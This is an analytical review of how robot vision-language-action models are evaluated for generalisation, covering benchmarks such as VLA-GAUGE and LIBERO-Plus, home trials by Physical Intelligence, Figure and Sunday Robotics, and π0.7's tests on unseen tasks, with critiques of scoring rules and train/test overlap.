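*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs on new tasks, first without perturbations and then with up to eight at once. Its 270 scenarios, built in LIBERO's simulator, include 45 for each of six abilities: visual perception, understanding instructions, common sense, spatial reasoning, choosing actions and combining skills. The in-distribution scenarios follow the task structures and layout rules of LIBERO's training data. The others go outside that range, for example with new kinds of object or new sequences of steps.

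Every model attempted each scenario 50 times without further training. For each ability d, the success rate SR(d) is the average over its scenarios, and the zero-shot score is the average over the six abilities:

ZS = (1/6) × Σ SR(d)

The calculation is the same for in-distribution scenarios, out-of-distribution scenarios and both combined. The table gives the scores of five models and the average of all 12, in percent.

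| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64.1 | 45.5 | 57.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 47.2 | 14.8 | 33.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 37.3 | 3.2 | 24.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 30.8 | 0.5 | 18.2 |
| SimpleVLA-RL | 12.3 | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| **Average of 12 models** | **32.9** | **7.2** | **22.3** |

The out-of-distribution average depends heavily on π0.5 and would be 3.7% without it. Nine of the 12 models never succeeded on tasks that required combining skills in unfamiliar ways.

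SimpleVLA-RL has the largest gap between its results here and on LIBERO, where its reported success rate is 99.1%. It scored only 12.3% on the in-distribution scenarios, so most of the gap appears before the tests leave the training distribution. LIBERO's test nearly repeats its training scenes, whereas these scenarios are new cases built by the same rules as the training ones. The time limit is also as strict as in LIBERO-X, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time.

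SimpleVLA-RL and RIPT-VLA both use reinforcement learning, which generalised better than imitation to unseen objects and new positions in Liu and colleagues' pick-and-place experiments. That advantage does not appear here. RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT, scored 6 points lower than OpenVLA-OFT. Practice on LIBERO's narrow set of starting layouts could explain the difference, though one pair of models can't establish that.

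### From two changes to eight

The robustness score in VLA-GAUGE, the R-Score, measures how much of its unperturbed performance a model keeps. Xiao and colleagues describe it in words but give no formula. It is presumably the percentage retained, so a score of 100 would then mean no loss. A few scores in the single-change tests are slightly above 100, which is consistent with this interpretation. The ratio is undefined for a scenario in which the model never succeeds even without changes. Such cases are common here, and the paper doesn't explain how it treats them.

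The team sorted the changes into three categories: what the camera images show, how the scene is arranged, and how the robot starts and moves. It then chose one combination of changes from a single category, one from two categories and one from all three. In half of the trials, on average, some settings also changed while the robot was working.

| Categories | Changes in the combination | Average R-Score | π0.5 | X-VLA |
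|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Action noise, robot start | 16.5 | 43.0 | 52.4 |
| Two | Action noise, target size, image shift, camera height | 8.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| Three | Action noise, target size, image shift, background, light direction, hidden image areas, colour of the placed object, image noise | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

If R is the plain ratio, π0.5's success rate fell from 57% without changes to about 25% under the first combination and 3% under the last. X-VLA ranked first of the 12 models under the first combination but second to last under the third.

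As categories are added, the number of changes also rises from two to four to eight, and only the first combination includes a change in the robot's starting position. The fall from 16.5 to 2.9 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding a category. Xiao and colleagues used π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA to look for settings that were especially damaging or separated the two models. For each number of categories, they then kept the combination that lowered both models' scores most without reducing both to zero. The scores therefore describe deliberately difficult conditions rather than typical ones, like those found by searching for the most misleading background in image recognition.

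A low score under many changes also does not show whether the changes reinforce each other. If eight changes acted independently and each cut a model's success rate to 65% of its original value, together they would cut it to 0.65⁸, or about 3%, of that value. To show an interaction, VLA-GAUGE would have to compare each combined score with the scores for the same changes tested separately, as LIBERO-Plus does for pairs.

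### Gains from training on perturbations

Fei and colleagues also built a training set for LIBERO-Plus. They replayed the actions from LIBERO's original demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. This produced over 20,000 trajectories, which they used to fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT. The baseline in the table is OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites together, without the altered scenes. The last column shows the reduction in failures.

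| Change in the test | Baseline, % | After training, % | Gain, in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 | 84% |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 50% |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 | 32% |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 | 30% |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 | 28% |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Robot start | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 | 11% |
| **All** | **67.9** | **79.5** | **11.6** | **36%** |

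Training covered six of the seven kinds of change, leaving out the robot's starting position. On that one, the model's failures fell by the smallest proportion, and even this gain depends on the baseline. The model did no better on robot starts than the standard OpenVLA-OFT, which has separate versions for each suite and had already scored 31.9%.

The training data reuses recorded actions, which explains much of this pattern. When only the camera moves, the recorded motion still solves the task, so the data can pair thousands of new images with correct actions. When the arm starts elsewhere, the recorded motion usually misses. Moving the target causes the same problem, and Fei and colleagues left such cases out because the automatically generated trajectories were unreliable. The policy learned to recognise familiar situations from new viewpoints, but its training data contained few new movements.

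Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on scenarios in which all 12 models had initially failed every time. They split the 27 such scenarios from the zero-shot tests into 21 for training and 6 for testing, and the 56 with combined changes into 45 and 11. They then added variations of the training scenarios and collected 50 successful trajectories for each, 16,450 in total. The zero-shot score on the test scenarios rose by 72.4 points and the robustness score by 31.8.

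π0.5 had initially failed in all of these scenarios, so its baseline was probably close to zero and the 72.4-point gain is roughly its final score. That score can't be compared with the 57.0% that π0.5 achieved on the full benchmark. The paper also reports a gain for each of the six abilities, including 83.0 points for spatial reasoning and 32.4 for combining skills. There were six test scenarios for the six abilities, so each figure seems to come from a single scenario. More attempts at that scenario would give a more precise success rate but wouldn't show how the model handles others.

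### What stayed out of training

Tests differ in how far they depart from training. The smallest departure is a new random start in a familiar scene. New scenes or tasks go further, followed by new settings of a familiar kind of change, such as an untried camera angle. The largest departure is a kind of change that never occurred in training. The two papers differ in what they held out from training.

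| Level | LIBERO-Plus | VLA-GAUGE, zero-shot tests | VLA-GAUGE, combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Same 40 tasks | New | New |
| Scenes | New textures and added objects | New | New |
| Settings of the change | Camera angles 5° away from training, different noise settings | No perturbations | Same settings as in training |
| Kind of change | New only for robot starts and moved targets | Same six abilities | Same four changes, in the same combination |

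The camera test in LIBERO-Plus therefore mostly measures interpolation, because the policy had not seen the exact test angles but had seen others about 5° away. The policy learned to handle a range of viewpoints rather than simply memorising them, but the test doesn't show how it would handle a camera outside that range.

In VLA-GAUGE's robustness training, by contrast, the policy practised with the same four simultaneous changes it would face in the test, although the test tasks and scenes were new. The training data even included the exact settings that Xiao and colleagues had kept for the test. The 31.8-point gain shows that experience with this combination carries over to other tasks, but it provides no evidence about a fifth change or a different combination.

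For comparison, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on the LIBERO-Plus training data and tested it under the same combination of changes. The robustness score rose by only 10.9 points, although the dataset contained more trajectories. They present this as evidence that their targeted data works better, but the LIBERO-Plus data included only one of the four changes in the test, the camera, and left out action noise, target size and shifted images. A fair test of combined against single changes would train a separate model on each of the four changes and another on all four together, in the same scenes.

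The smaller gain is arguably closer to evidence of generalisation than the 31.8-point gain. The model improved under a combination of changes it had never been trained on, and most of those changes were new to its fine-tuning data. The test used only 11 scenarios, so the result needs repeating.

### Good engineering, weak evidence

There is a strong practical case for training on expected changes. A warehouse operator who knows that people bump into cameras wants a robot that keeps working afterwards, whether that ability came from pretraining or from thousands of altered images. The data is easy to produce in simulation. In LIBERO-Plus, training on it removed 84% of the failures under camera changes, at viewpoints that were not in the training set. Testing a policy for weaknesses and then collecting data to fix them is also ordinary engineering, provided that the final test uses different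 scenes.

The argument against training on these changes is that a good score on moved cameras, for example, then shows mainly that the designers anticipated moved cameras. The same is true of augmentation chosen to suit video backgrounds. In LIBERO-Plus, the gain over the standard baseline disappears on the one kind of change that was absent from training. The overall gain of 11.6 points hides this because it averages over seven kinds of change, six of which appeared in training.

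If one model was trained on LIBERO-Plus's changes and another was not, the difference between their scores reflects training data as much as the models themselves. Even if both scores are accurate, they may not show which model would cope better with a change that neither was trained on.

The two cases conflict only when someone uses the same number for both purposes. A test for a known workplace should use new scenes and settings from the range of changes expected there. To support a claim about generalisation, the test should include a whole kind of change that was left out of training. Fei and colleagues did this for the robot's starting state because their method couldn't generate suitable data. A fuller experiment would train seven versions of the policy, each without a different one of the seven kinds of change, and test each on the kind it had missed. Training on single changes and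 testing on pairs would show whether a policy can combine what it has learned.

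## Robots in homes they were not trained in

In a home where a robot was not trained, the rooms, furniture, objects and lighting are all new to it at once. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Sunday Robotics have each tested robots in such homes and published the results. The companies ran and scored these tests themselves, and they define success too differently for their percentages to be ranked against each other.

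### A hundred homes and much else

Physical Intelligence designed π0.5, the VLA that did best on several of the simulated benchmarks, to work in unfamiliar homes. It controls a robot with two arms, four cameras and a wheeled base. Its training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*), but 97.6% of the examples in the first of two training stages came from other sources. The table lists these sources and one added in the second stage, with the effect of leaving each one out.

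| Source | What it contains | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arms in many homes | Similar tasks by lighter robots that are easier to transport | Significantly worse |
| Laboratory robots | Many robot types and tasks, from folding shirts to grinding coffee | Significantly worse |
| Subtask labels | Short descriptions of each step, such as "pick up pillow" | Significantly worse |
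| Web data | Captions, questions about images, locations of objects | Mixed results on chores, significantly worse with unseen kinds of object |
| Verbal instructions (second stage) | People telling a robot which step to do next | Significantly worse |

The subtask labels matter because π0.5 works in two steps. Given an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", it first outputs a subtask in words and then computes the motion for that subtask:

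P(s, a | o, l) = P(s | o, l) × P(a | o, s)

Here o stands for the camera images and joint positions, l for the instruction, s for the subtask and a for the next stretch of motion. The motion depends on the instruction only through the subtask, so if the subtask is badly chosen, the robot does the wrong job even if it moves well. π0.5 scored higher when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them. The second-best version was trained on subtask labels but didn't choose subtasks when running, so much of the benefit comes from that training.

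### Points for each step

Black and colleagues scored robots on four chores that all appear in the training data, so only the rooms, layouts and objects were new. They tested three of the chores in three real homes, with ten trials of each chore per home. To compare models, they ran about 40 trials per model in mock kitchens and bedrooms, where they could repeat the same conditions.

| Chore | One point for each of these | Maximum |
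|---|---|---|
| Dishes in sink | Each of four dishes picked up, each of four placed in the sink | 8 |
| Item in drawer | Item picked up, drawer opened, item inside, drawer closed | 4 |
| Laundry in basket | Garment picked up, placed in or on the basket, fully inside | 3 |
| Make the bed | Blanket over the sheets, first pillow in place, second pillow in place, blanket very neat, pillows very neat | 5 |

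The reported score is the percentage of points earned, so it measures progress rather than success rate. A robot that lifts all four dishes but drops each one beside the sink scores 50%. An average of 80% over ten trials could mean that the robot got every dish into the sink in eight trials and scored zero in the other two, or that it never got all four into the sink in any trial.

The team also excluded cancelled episodes from the results, including those that ended because the robot broke down. That is reasonable when comparing two models on the same hardware, but someone using the robot at home would count a breakdown as a failure.

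### More homes, same amount of data

Black and colleagues tested how much the variety of homes matters by training versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct training samples for each version, so that only the variety differed. Average progress on the four chores generally rose with the number of locations.

The curve resembles the Procgen results, where more training levels improved play on new ones, but its horizontal axis does not count all the homes in the training data. Every version had already trained on the other robot data, which includes fixed arms in many homes, so the version with three locations had seen far more than three homes, though not from a mobile robot. A robot trained without that data might need many more locations to perform as well.

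A further comparison asked how much a model gains from training in the very rooms where it will be tested.

| Mobile-robot data from | Other training sources | Progress in the test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 104 other locations | Yes | Reference |
| The test rooms | Yes | Similar to the reference |
| 104 other locations | No | Significantly worse |
| The test rooms | No | Significantly worse |

With the full training mixture, training π0.5 in the test rooms brought little further improvement. If that holds, most of its remaining failures would also occur in familiar rooms. Forty trials can reveal only a fairly large difference, though, so there could still be a modest generalisation gap even though performance was reported as "similar". The test rooms were also mock rooms, although Black and colleagues found performance there representative of performance in real homes.

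Another test checked whether the robot followed instructions by asking it to move a named object from among five on a kitchen counter. Black and colleagues placed that object further away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would pick it only about 20% of the time. Training on data from more locations improved both the choice of object and the success rate, and did so faster for familiar kinds of object than for kinds absent from the robot data, such as funnels and pill bottles. Removing the web data reduced performance most on the unfamiliar kinds. Black and colleagues suspect that the model learned about such objects from web images, in which case the objects were probably not new to it.

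The robot's reported failures include being unable to handle unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets in some homes. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. The model also keeps little memory of what it has seen, which limits it in tasks such as working across several rooms or remembering where things belong. Only the handle and cabinet failures depend on the particular home, which is consistent with the result for the model trained in the test rooms.

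### Ten steps at 95%

A robot's partial-credit score and whole-task success rate can differ greatly. If a chore has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the robot completes all of them with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 95% each, that probability is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

That robot could appear in a results table with any of three scores:

| Scoring rule | Score |
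|---|---|
| Share of steps completed, if the robot carries on after a failed step | 95% |
| Share of steps completed, if the first failure ends the episode | 76% |
| Share of episodes with every step completed | 60% |

Without retries, a robot needs to succeed at about 99% of steps to finish 90% of ten-step chores. If a robot that succeeds at 95% of steps notices each failure and tries the step once more with the same chance of success, a step fails for good only 0.25% of the time, and the robot finishes 97.5% of the chores.

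The steps of a real task are rarely independent. When an awkward room makes several steps harder at once, failures tend to fall in the same attempts, and whole-task success is higher than the pⁿ expected from independent steps. Partial credit still helps researchers see near misses, as in the pancake task. A resident may accept a bed with one pillow on the floor but not a drawer left open.

### Thirty rented homes

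Figure gave no partial credit when it tested Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls its humanoid robot. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that the robot was doing tasks there "without any new training". This claim applies only to the homes, because the robots had received task-specific training elsewhere, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* explains. Figure derived three policies from one pretrained model, one for each chore.

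Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a news report on the test, gives the scoring rules, which Figure set in advance.

| Chore | What counts as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Fold towels | Every towel folded, with its four corners within an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
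| Make a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, fabric smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

A trial also failed if a person had to step in for safety. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes, and Figure did not use the test results to choose it. The graders worked blind. Before the experiments, Figure set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the test. An AI model, and then people, checked that none of these items appeared in the task-specific data. These safeguards are better than those in most robot demonstrations.

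The check on objects covered only the task-specific data. Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people going about everyday activities. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, reports that none of the three chores makes up more than 1.9% of the Index pretraining data. That could still be a lot of footage, because Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, 1.9% of a single day's growth would be roughly 960 hours. The pretraining data may well include many people folding towels in many homes.

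*Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column by Леви in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. That is an average of 14 attempts per home, and attempts in the same home are not fully independent. The rate also pools three very different chores, so the robot could nearly always succeed at one and mostly fail at another.

Figure's videos show some recovery from mistakes. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a run in which the robot missed its grasp on the last object and tried again from another angle. A person had handed it the basket in that run. In another, it folded four towels in a little over five minutes, almost without error. Adcock posted four hours of footage, far more than the usual short clip. That would be only about 34 seconds for each of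 420 attempts, so the footage probably shows only a selection.

### From 9% to 56%

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a second model that started from random weights. Both had the same architecture, training settings, task-specific data and evaluation. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 was pretrained on Index. Infobae and several other outlets give the second model's success rate as 9%, while Леви gives 8.3%. The next table shows the gain over each baseline.

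| Number | From 9% | From 8.3% | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 47 | 48 | How many more chores get done in every 100 attempts? |
| Ratio of success rates | 6.2 | 6.7 | How many times as often does the robot succeed? |
| Relative gain | 522% | 575% | How large is the gain compared with the starting rate? |
| Reduction in failures | 52% | 52% | What share of the failures has gone? |

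A disagreement of 0.7 points about the baseline changes the relative gain by more than 50 percentage points but hardly affects the gain in points or the reduction in failures. The relative gain is large partly because the second model rarely succeeded. For someone deciding whether to let the robot do laundry unsupervised, the 56% success rate is more useful than any of these comparisons, because it means that 44 of every 100 attempts failed.

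The comparison is good evidence that Index pretraining helps a robot do practised chores in new homes. It doesn't measure how much worse the robot performs there than in familiar homes, because that requires a score from familiar homes too. It also doesn't show that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining. The baseline model had no pretraining, which makes it weak by current standards, because most VLAs, including Figure's previous system, Helix 02, start from a pretrained vision-language model. To isolate the value of human video, Figure would have to compare Index with ordinary vision-language pretraining in the same homes.

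腾讯科技 describes another comparison that comes closer to measuring how much performance a robot loses in a new home. Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often as a Helix 02 policy trained on data from Figure's test location, and needed only half as much task-specific data. This resembles Black and colleagues' comparison with a model trained in the test rooms, but Helix 02 also had different pretraining, so the result doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of training on data from the test location.

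Figure also trained four models on growing portions of Index, the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. The models' error in predicting the robot's next action in recorded data fell smoothly with each doubling of the training data. Figure forecast the error of the model trained on the most data from the other three, and missed by 0.54% of the total change. Black and colleagues' curve plots progress on chores in unseen rooms, which is closer to what a user wants than prediction error, but it varies the number of locations rather than the amount of data.

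### 99.1% on laundry

Two months before Figure's announcement, Sunday Robotics reported in *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) that its wheeled robot, Memo, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in unseen homes. The model, ACT-2, received no data from those homes or their garments and was not adjusted there. This rate is not comparable with Figure's 56%, because the two companies counted different things.

| | Helix 2.5 | ACT-2 |
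|---|---|---|
| One trial | A whole chore, such as collecting 13 to 15 toys | One garment |
| Success | Every item meets the standard | The garment is folded and stacked |
| Untidy folds | A failure if towel corners are more than an inch apart | A success, with a lower quality rating |
| Time limit | 1 to 3 minutes per item | None stated |
| Human help | Any safety intervention is a failure | All counted attempts were "autonomous" |
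| Number of homes | 30 | Not stated |

A success rate depends heavily on whether it counts single items or whole chores. A robot that put each toy away with a probability of 96% would clear a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time. A robot that folded each garment with a probability of 99.1% would fold 14 in a row 88% of the time. These figures are illustrations, since neither company tested the other's chore, and a humanoid walking around a room can fail in more ways than a robot working at a bed.

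The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. Sunday rated each completed fold out of five stars and took one off for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. Of the completed folds, 73.8% had no such flaw. If only those counted as successes, the rate over all 785 attempts would be 73% instead of 99.1%. Figure's rule for towel corners is stricter, at one inch. Sunday also left out socks, underwear and bras, which is fair for a folding test because people usually pair, sort or hang them, but a real laundry basket contains them.

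It is harder to compare how much human help each test allowed. Readers can't tell from Sunday's phrase "785 autonomous attempts" whether the company counted attempts in which a person stepped in as failures or left them out. This will matter more once such robots are on sale. Market Business News reports that 1X, another maker of humanoids, plans to let owners schedule an expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks remotely. A success rate for such a robot would mean little without a figure for how often the expert took over.

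Sunday compared scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions at several amounts of pretraining, a comparison that Figure's result lacks. Every version received the same further training on folding. The rates in the table are percentages, each from 50 evaluations.

| Share of pretraining data | 0% | 12% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
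| New homes, garments and layouts | 14 | 90 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| Generalisation gap, in points | 82 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Without pretraining, the robot folded almost perfectly in familiar conditions but failed most of the time elsewhere. A company that tested only in its own rooms would have missed this problem. The 14% is close to Figure's 9% for a model without pretraining, but the tasks differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

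In another set of results in the same post, success rates rise more slowly with more pretraining data. Models with one-eighth of the pretraining data succeeded 75.6% of the time when Sunday selected high-quality data and 43.8% when it sampled uniformly, compared with 90% in the table above. Sunday doesn't explain the difference. Pretraining helps in both sets of results, but how quickly the gap closes depends on which set is more representative.

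### An outside assessment

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review of robot capabilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain placed each task on a five-stage scale from early research to production. Folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom reached the middle stage, "validated in lab", which means robots had shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability in controlled settings. Cleaning a kitchen was one stage lower, because no robot had done the whole job.

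They found that companies rarely demonstrate transfer to new places and objects, and advised readers not to assume it without an explicit test. Physical Intelligence was one of the exceptions. They considered π0.5's bedroom tidying the most complete demonstration of that task, but noted that the robot often fails on the first try. A progress score can hide this because a pillow placed on the third attempt earns the same points as one placed on the first.

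Rivière and Denain wrote that the setting of an earlier Figure demonstration, in which a robot tidied a sofa area, looked controlled and gave no sign of transfer to new locations. Helix 2.5 addresses that objection with 30 homes, but it doesn't reach the reliability they consider commercially important. They estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market even at about $20,000. By Sunday's count, ACT-2 exceeds 90%, but only for folding single garments, which is part of one of the two chores.

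The review also suggests that robots may handle a new home more easily than familiar objects in a new state. A dishwasher can be nearly empty or nearly full, and food on a plate can be fresh or dried on. Sunday's test includes some such variation because crumpled clothes rarely lie the same way twice, though toys and pillows vary much less.

Rivière and Denain assessed existing evidence, much of it from the companies, and did not run their own trials. Outside researchers have tested π0.5 in simulators, but the home results for all three systems come from the companies. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that Figure's results have not been independently peer reviewed, and the robotics site humanoid.guide describes all of Sunday's figures as the company's own evaluation. Sunday plans to place robots with families this autumn, where they will have to handle whatever laundry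 each household has.

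## Tasks absent from the training data

π0.5, Helix 2.5 and ACT-2 did chores in unfamiliar homes, but they had been trained on all of those chores elsewhere. Owners will also ask for things that the robot was never trained to do. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a VLA that it says shows early signs of compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine skills from familiar tasks to do a new one. Language models do this routinely. For example, one that can translate into French and write a particular file format can also write a French translation in that format. Robot policies had shown little of this ability, and most of the models on VLA-GAUGE failed at it completely.

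### What goes into a π0.7 prompt

Most VLAs receive a short instruction along with their camera images. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a much fuller prompt. The model predicts the next stretch of motion a from recent observations o and a prompt C:

P(a | o, C), with C = (l, s, g, m, c)

Here l is the overall instruction, s the current subtask in words, g a set of subgoal images, m a set of labels describing the episode, and c the type of motor command. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the model also works when some are missing.

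As in π0.5, the subtask is one short step of a longer job, such as "pick up the peeler". Either a second, high-level policy or a person can supply it.

The episode labels give the length of the recording, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. They let the company train on slow, clumsy and failed episodes, which would otherwise teach the model bad habits. At test time the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, using the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their folding data and then all of it, each with and without labels. The versions with labels kept improving as lower-quality data was added, while those without could get worse.

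A subgoal image shows what a camera should see once the robot has made progress on the subtask. It can show details that the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle. A separate image-generating model produces these images from the current view and the subtask, and replaces them when the subtask changes or after four seconds. Because this model was first trained on web images, it can contribute knowledge that the robot data lacks.

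### The air fryer, with and without a coach

In the best-known test, a mobile robot with two arms had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. According to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task when it received just the instruction. It succeeded when a person then gave it step-by-step commands such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

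The test awards one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. Ai and colleagues show the average progress in a bar chart but don't state the number of trials. They report that π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly with the same coaching, so following unfamiliar commands step by step was already an advance.

The coach, though, chooses each subtask for the robot and can repeat a command after a failed grasp. The paper doesn't report how often that happened. The coached result therefore shows that π0.7 can carry out short steps with an unfamiliar appliance, while the unaided attempt is the relevant evidence on whether it can work out which steps the appliance needs. π0.5 had needed no coaching on familiar chores.

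After several coached runs, the company fine-tuned the high-level policy on the recorded commands, and the policy then directed the robot about as well as the coach had. This is useful because talking a robot through a job is much easier than operating its arms by remote control. But the task was no longer unseen, since the policy had trained on the correct sequence of steps.

π0.7 did better without a coach on short tasks. Ai and colleagues report that it could press the plunger of a French press, scoop rice into a cooker, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan, although they had collected no robot data for any of these. The kitchen tasks that needed coaching have several stages and take up to five minutes. Overall, they put π0.7's success rate at 60–80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, while seen tasks often exceed 90%.

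### Folding shirts with another robot

The other main result concerns a familiar task on a different robot. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data with small, light two-armed robots and none with its UR5e system, a pair of heavy industrial arms that π0.7 had trained with on other tasks. When given generated subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its first attempts to fold T-shirts with the UR5e arms.

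For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced remote operators tried the same task. They averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each had three trials and no warm-up.

| | Points earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

A fold counted as a success only if it earned all six points, three for making the folds and three for the quality of the result. The human success rate of 80.6% doesn't fit 30 pass-or-fail trials, which can give 80.0% or 83.3% but nothing in between. The paper doesn't give the number of trials for π0.7, so readers can't tell how closely the two rates really agree.

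"Matching humans" here means only matching operators who were remotely steering heavy arms with imprecise grippers, and who would have done far better with their own hands. Each shirt also started flat on the table, which is easier than starting with crumpled laundry, as in Sunday's test.

Even so, this is good evidence of recombination. It resembles Kirk and colleagues' friction and gravity example, in which each value is familiar but the two have never occurred together. π0.7 also couldn't just replay the small robots' motions. Their operators often approached the cloth with a tilted gripper, whereas π0.7 lowered the UR5e's gripper vertically, which suits the larger arms. In a related test, a single-armed UR5e put a shirt in a bag by itself, although the training data showed one arm holding the bag open while the other put the shirt in.

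### How new was the air fryer?

Physical Intelligence searched at length through its training data to find where π0.7 had learned about air fryers. It found two of its own episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer, plus footage from DROID, an open-source dataset recorded with a Franka robot arm. The company considers these episodes quite different from what the robot did in the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees, pointing out that the arm in the DROID footage opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is structurally very close to loading a sweet potato.

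Setting the scored steps beside the known footage shows how much of the test had a precedent.

| Scored step | Closest known training footage |
|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | A Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer |
| Pick up the sweet potato | None identified, but picking up objects is among the commonest robot skills |
| Put it in the air fryer | The Franka arm puts a bottle in the drawer |
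| Close the air fryer | A robot pushes the basket in |

The company can fairly reply that the footage shows a different robot, object and setting, but the shirt experiment weakens this defence. If π0.7 can transfer folding from small arms to heavy ones, it may also be able to transfer air-fryer loading from a Franka arm to a mobile robot. However, the company had collected plenty of folding data and found only a handful of air-fryer episodes.

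The Decoder's argument also has a gap, because the footage shows only that the model could have learned the task from a close example, not that it did. If the model had recalled that example, one might expect the robot to have finished without a coach. Recorded motions of a single Franka arm also wouldn't work on a mobile robot with two different arms. The footage more plausibly taught the model what an air fryer is and how its drawer moves, which web images and videos of people could also have done.

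A direct test would be to retrain the model without any air-fryer footage and repeat the trials. Ai and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in which retraining without the most varied 20% of the robot data lowered success on unseen short tasks much more than retraining without a random 20%. Variety probably does improve generalisation, as they conclude, but the most varied data is also the most likely to contain a near match for an unusual task, so the experiment can't show whether the loss of variety or the loss of near matches caused the drop. Removing only the closest matches might not separate these explanations either, because looser matches can also matter, as they did for CLIP's skill with sketches.

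Ai and colleagues concede that their dataset is too large for them to establish definitively which tasks are unseen, since related skills may appear under another label or as part of another task. They argue that remixing known behaviours is "the essence of compositional generalization", and that the practical benefit is similar whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of known ones.

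Recombination is an achievement, since a policy in LIBERO-PRO could do two stove tasks separately but couldn't combine them. How great an achievement it is depends on the size of the parts. Learning to load an air fryer from footage of ovens, drawers and potatoes would be a much greater feat than learning it from footage of air fryers being opened, filled and closed. If any degree of overlap counts as recombination, no result could disprove the claim that a policy recombines what it has learned.

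The practical argument holds for the air fryer but not for the owner's next appliance, such as an unusual coffee machine. The air-fryer result is little guide to whether the robot will manage the new machine if success depends on a few related episodes that happened to be in the data. The result is much more informative if success comes from a general grasp of drawers, lids and knobs.

### When the familiar action is the wrong one

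Some of π0.7's other tests avoid most of this dispute because they reverse a pattern in the training data. In training, robots clearing a table had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The reversed test asked for seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub, with one point per object. A robot that followed the training pattern would score zero, so a close match in the training data would hurt its score. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6.

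The picking and placing were familiar, and only the pairing of objects with containers was new. This is a modest recombination, but the training footage alone can't easily account for the result. The test resembles the swapped instructions in LIBERO-Plus, on which OpenVLA-OFT failed almost completely.

In a second reversed test, the robot had to move a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge, although the training data only showed the opposite direction. Subgoal images were critical here. However, the scoring is less strict, because four of the six points are for opening and closing the two doors. A robot could therefore score 67% without touching the plate.

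### Twenty-three tasks kept out of training

With a smaller dataset and a simulator, researchers can fix the list of training tasks in advance. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) does this in AGNOSTOS, a benchmark that uses RLBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Under the usual RLBench protocol, researchers train and test a policy on variations of the same 18 tasks (*Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, 2026). AGNOSTOS keeps those 18 for training, with 200 demonstrations of each, and tests on 23 others.

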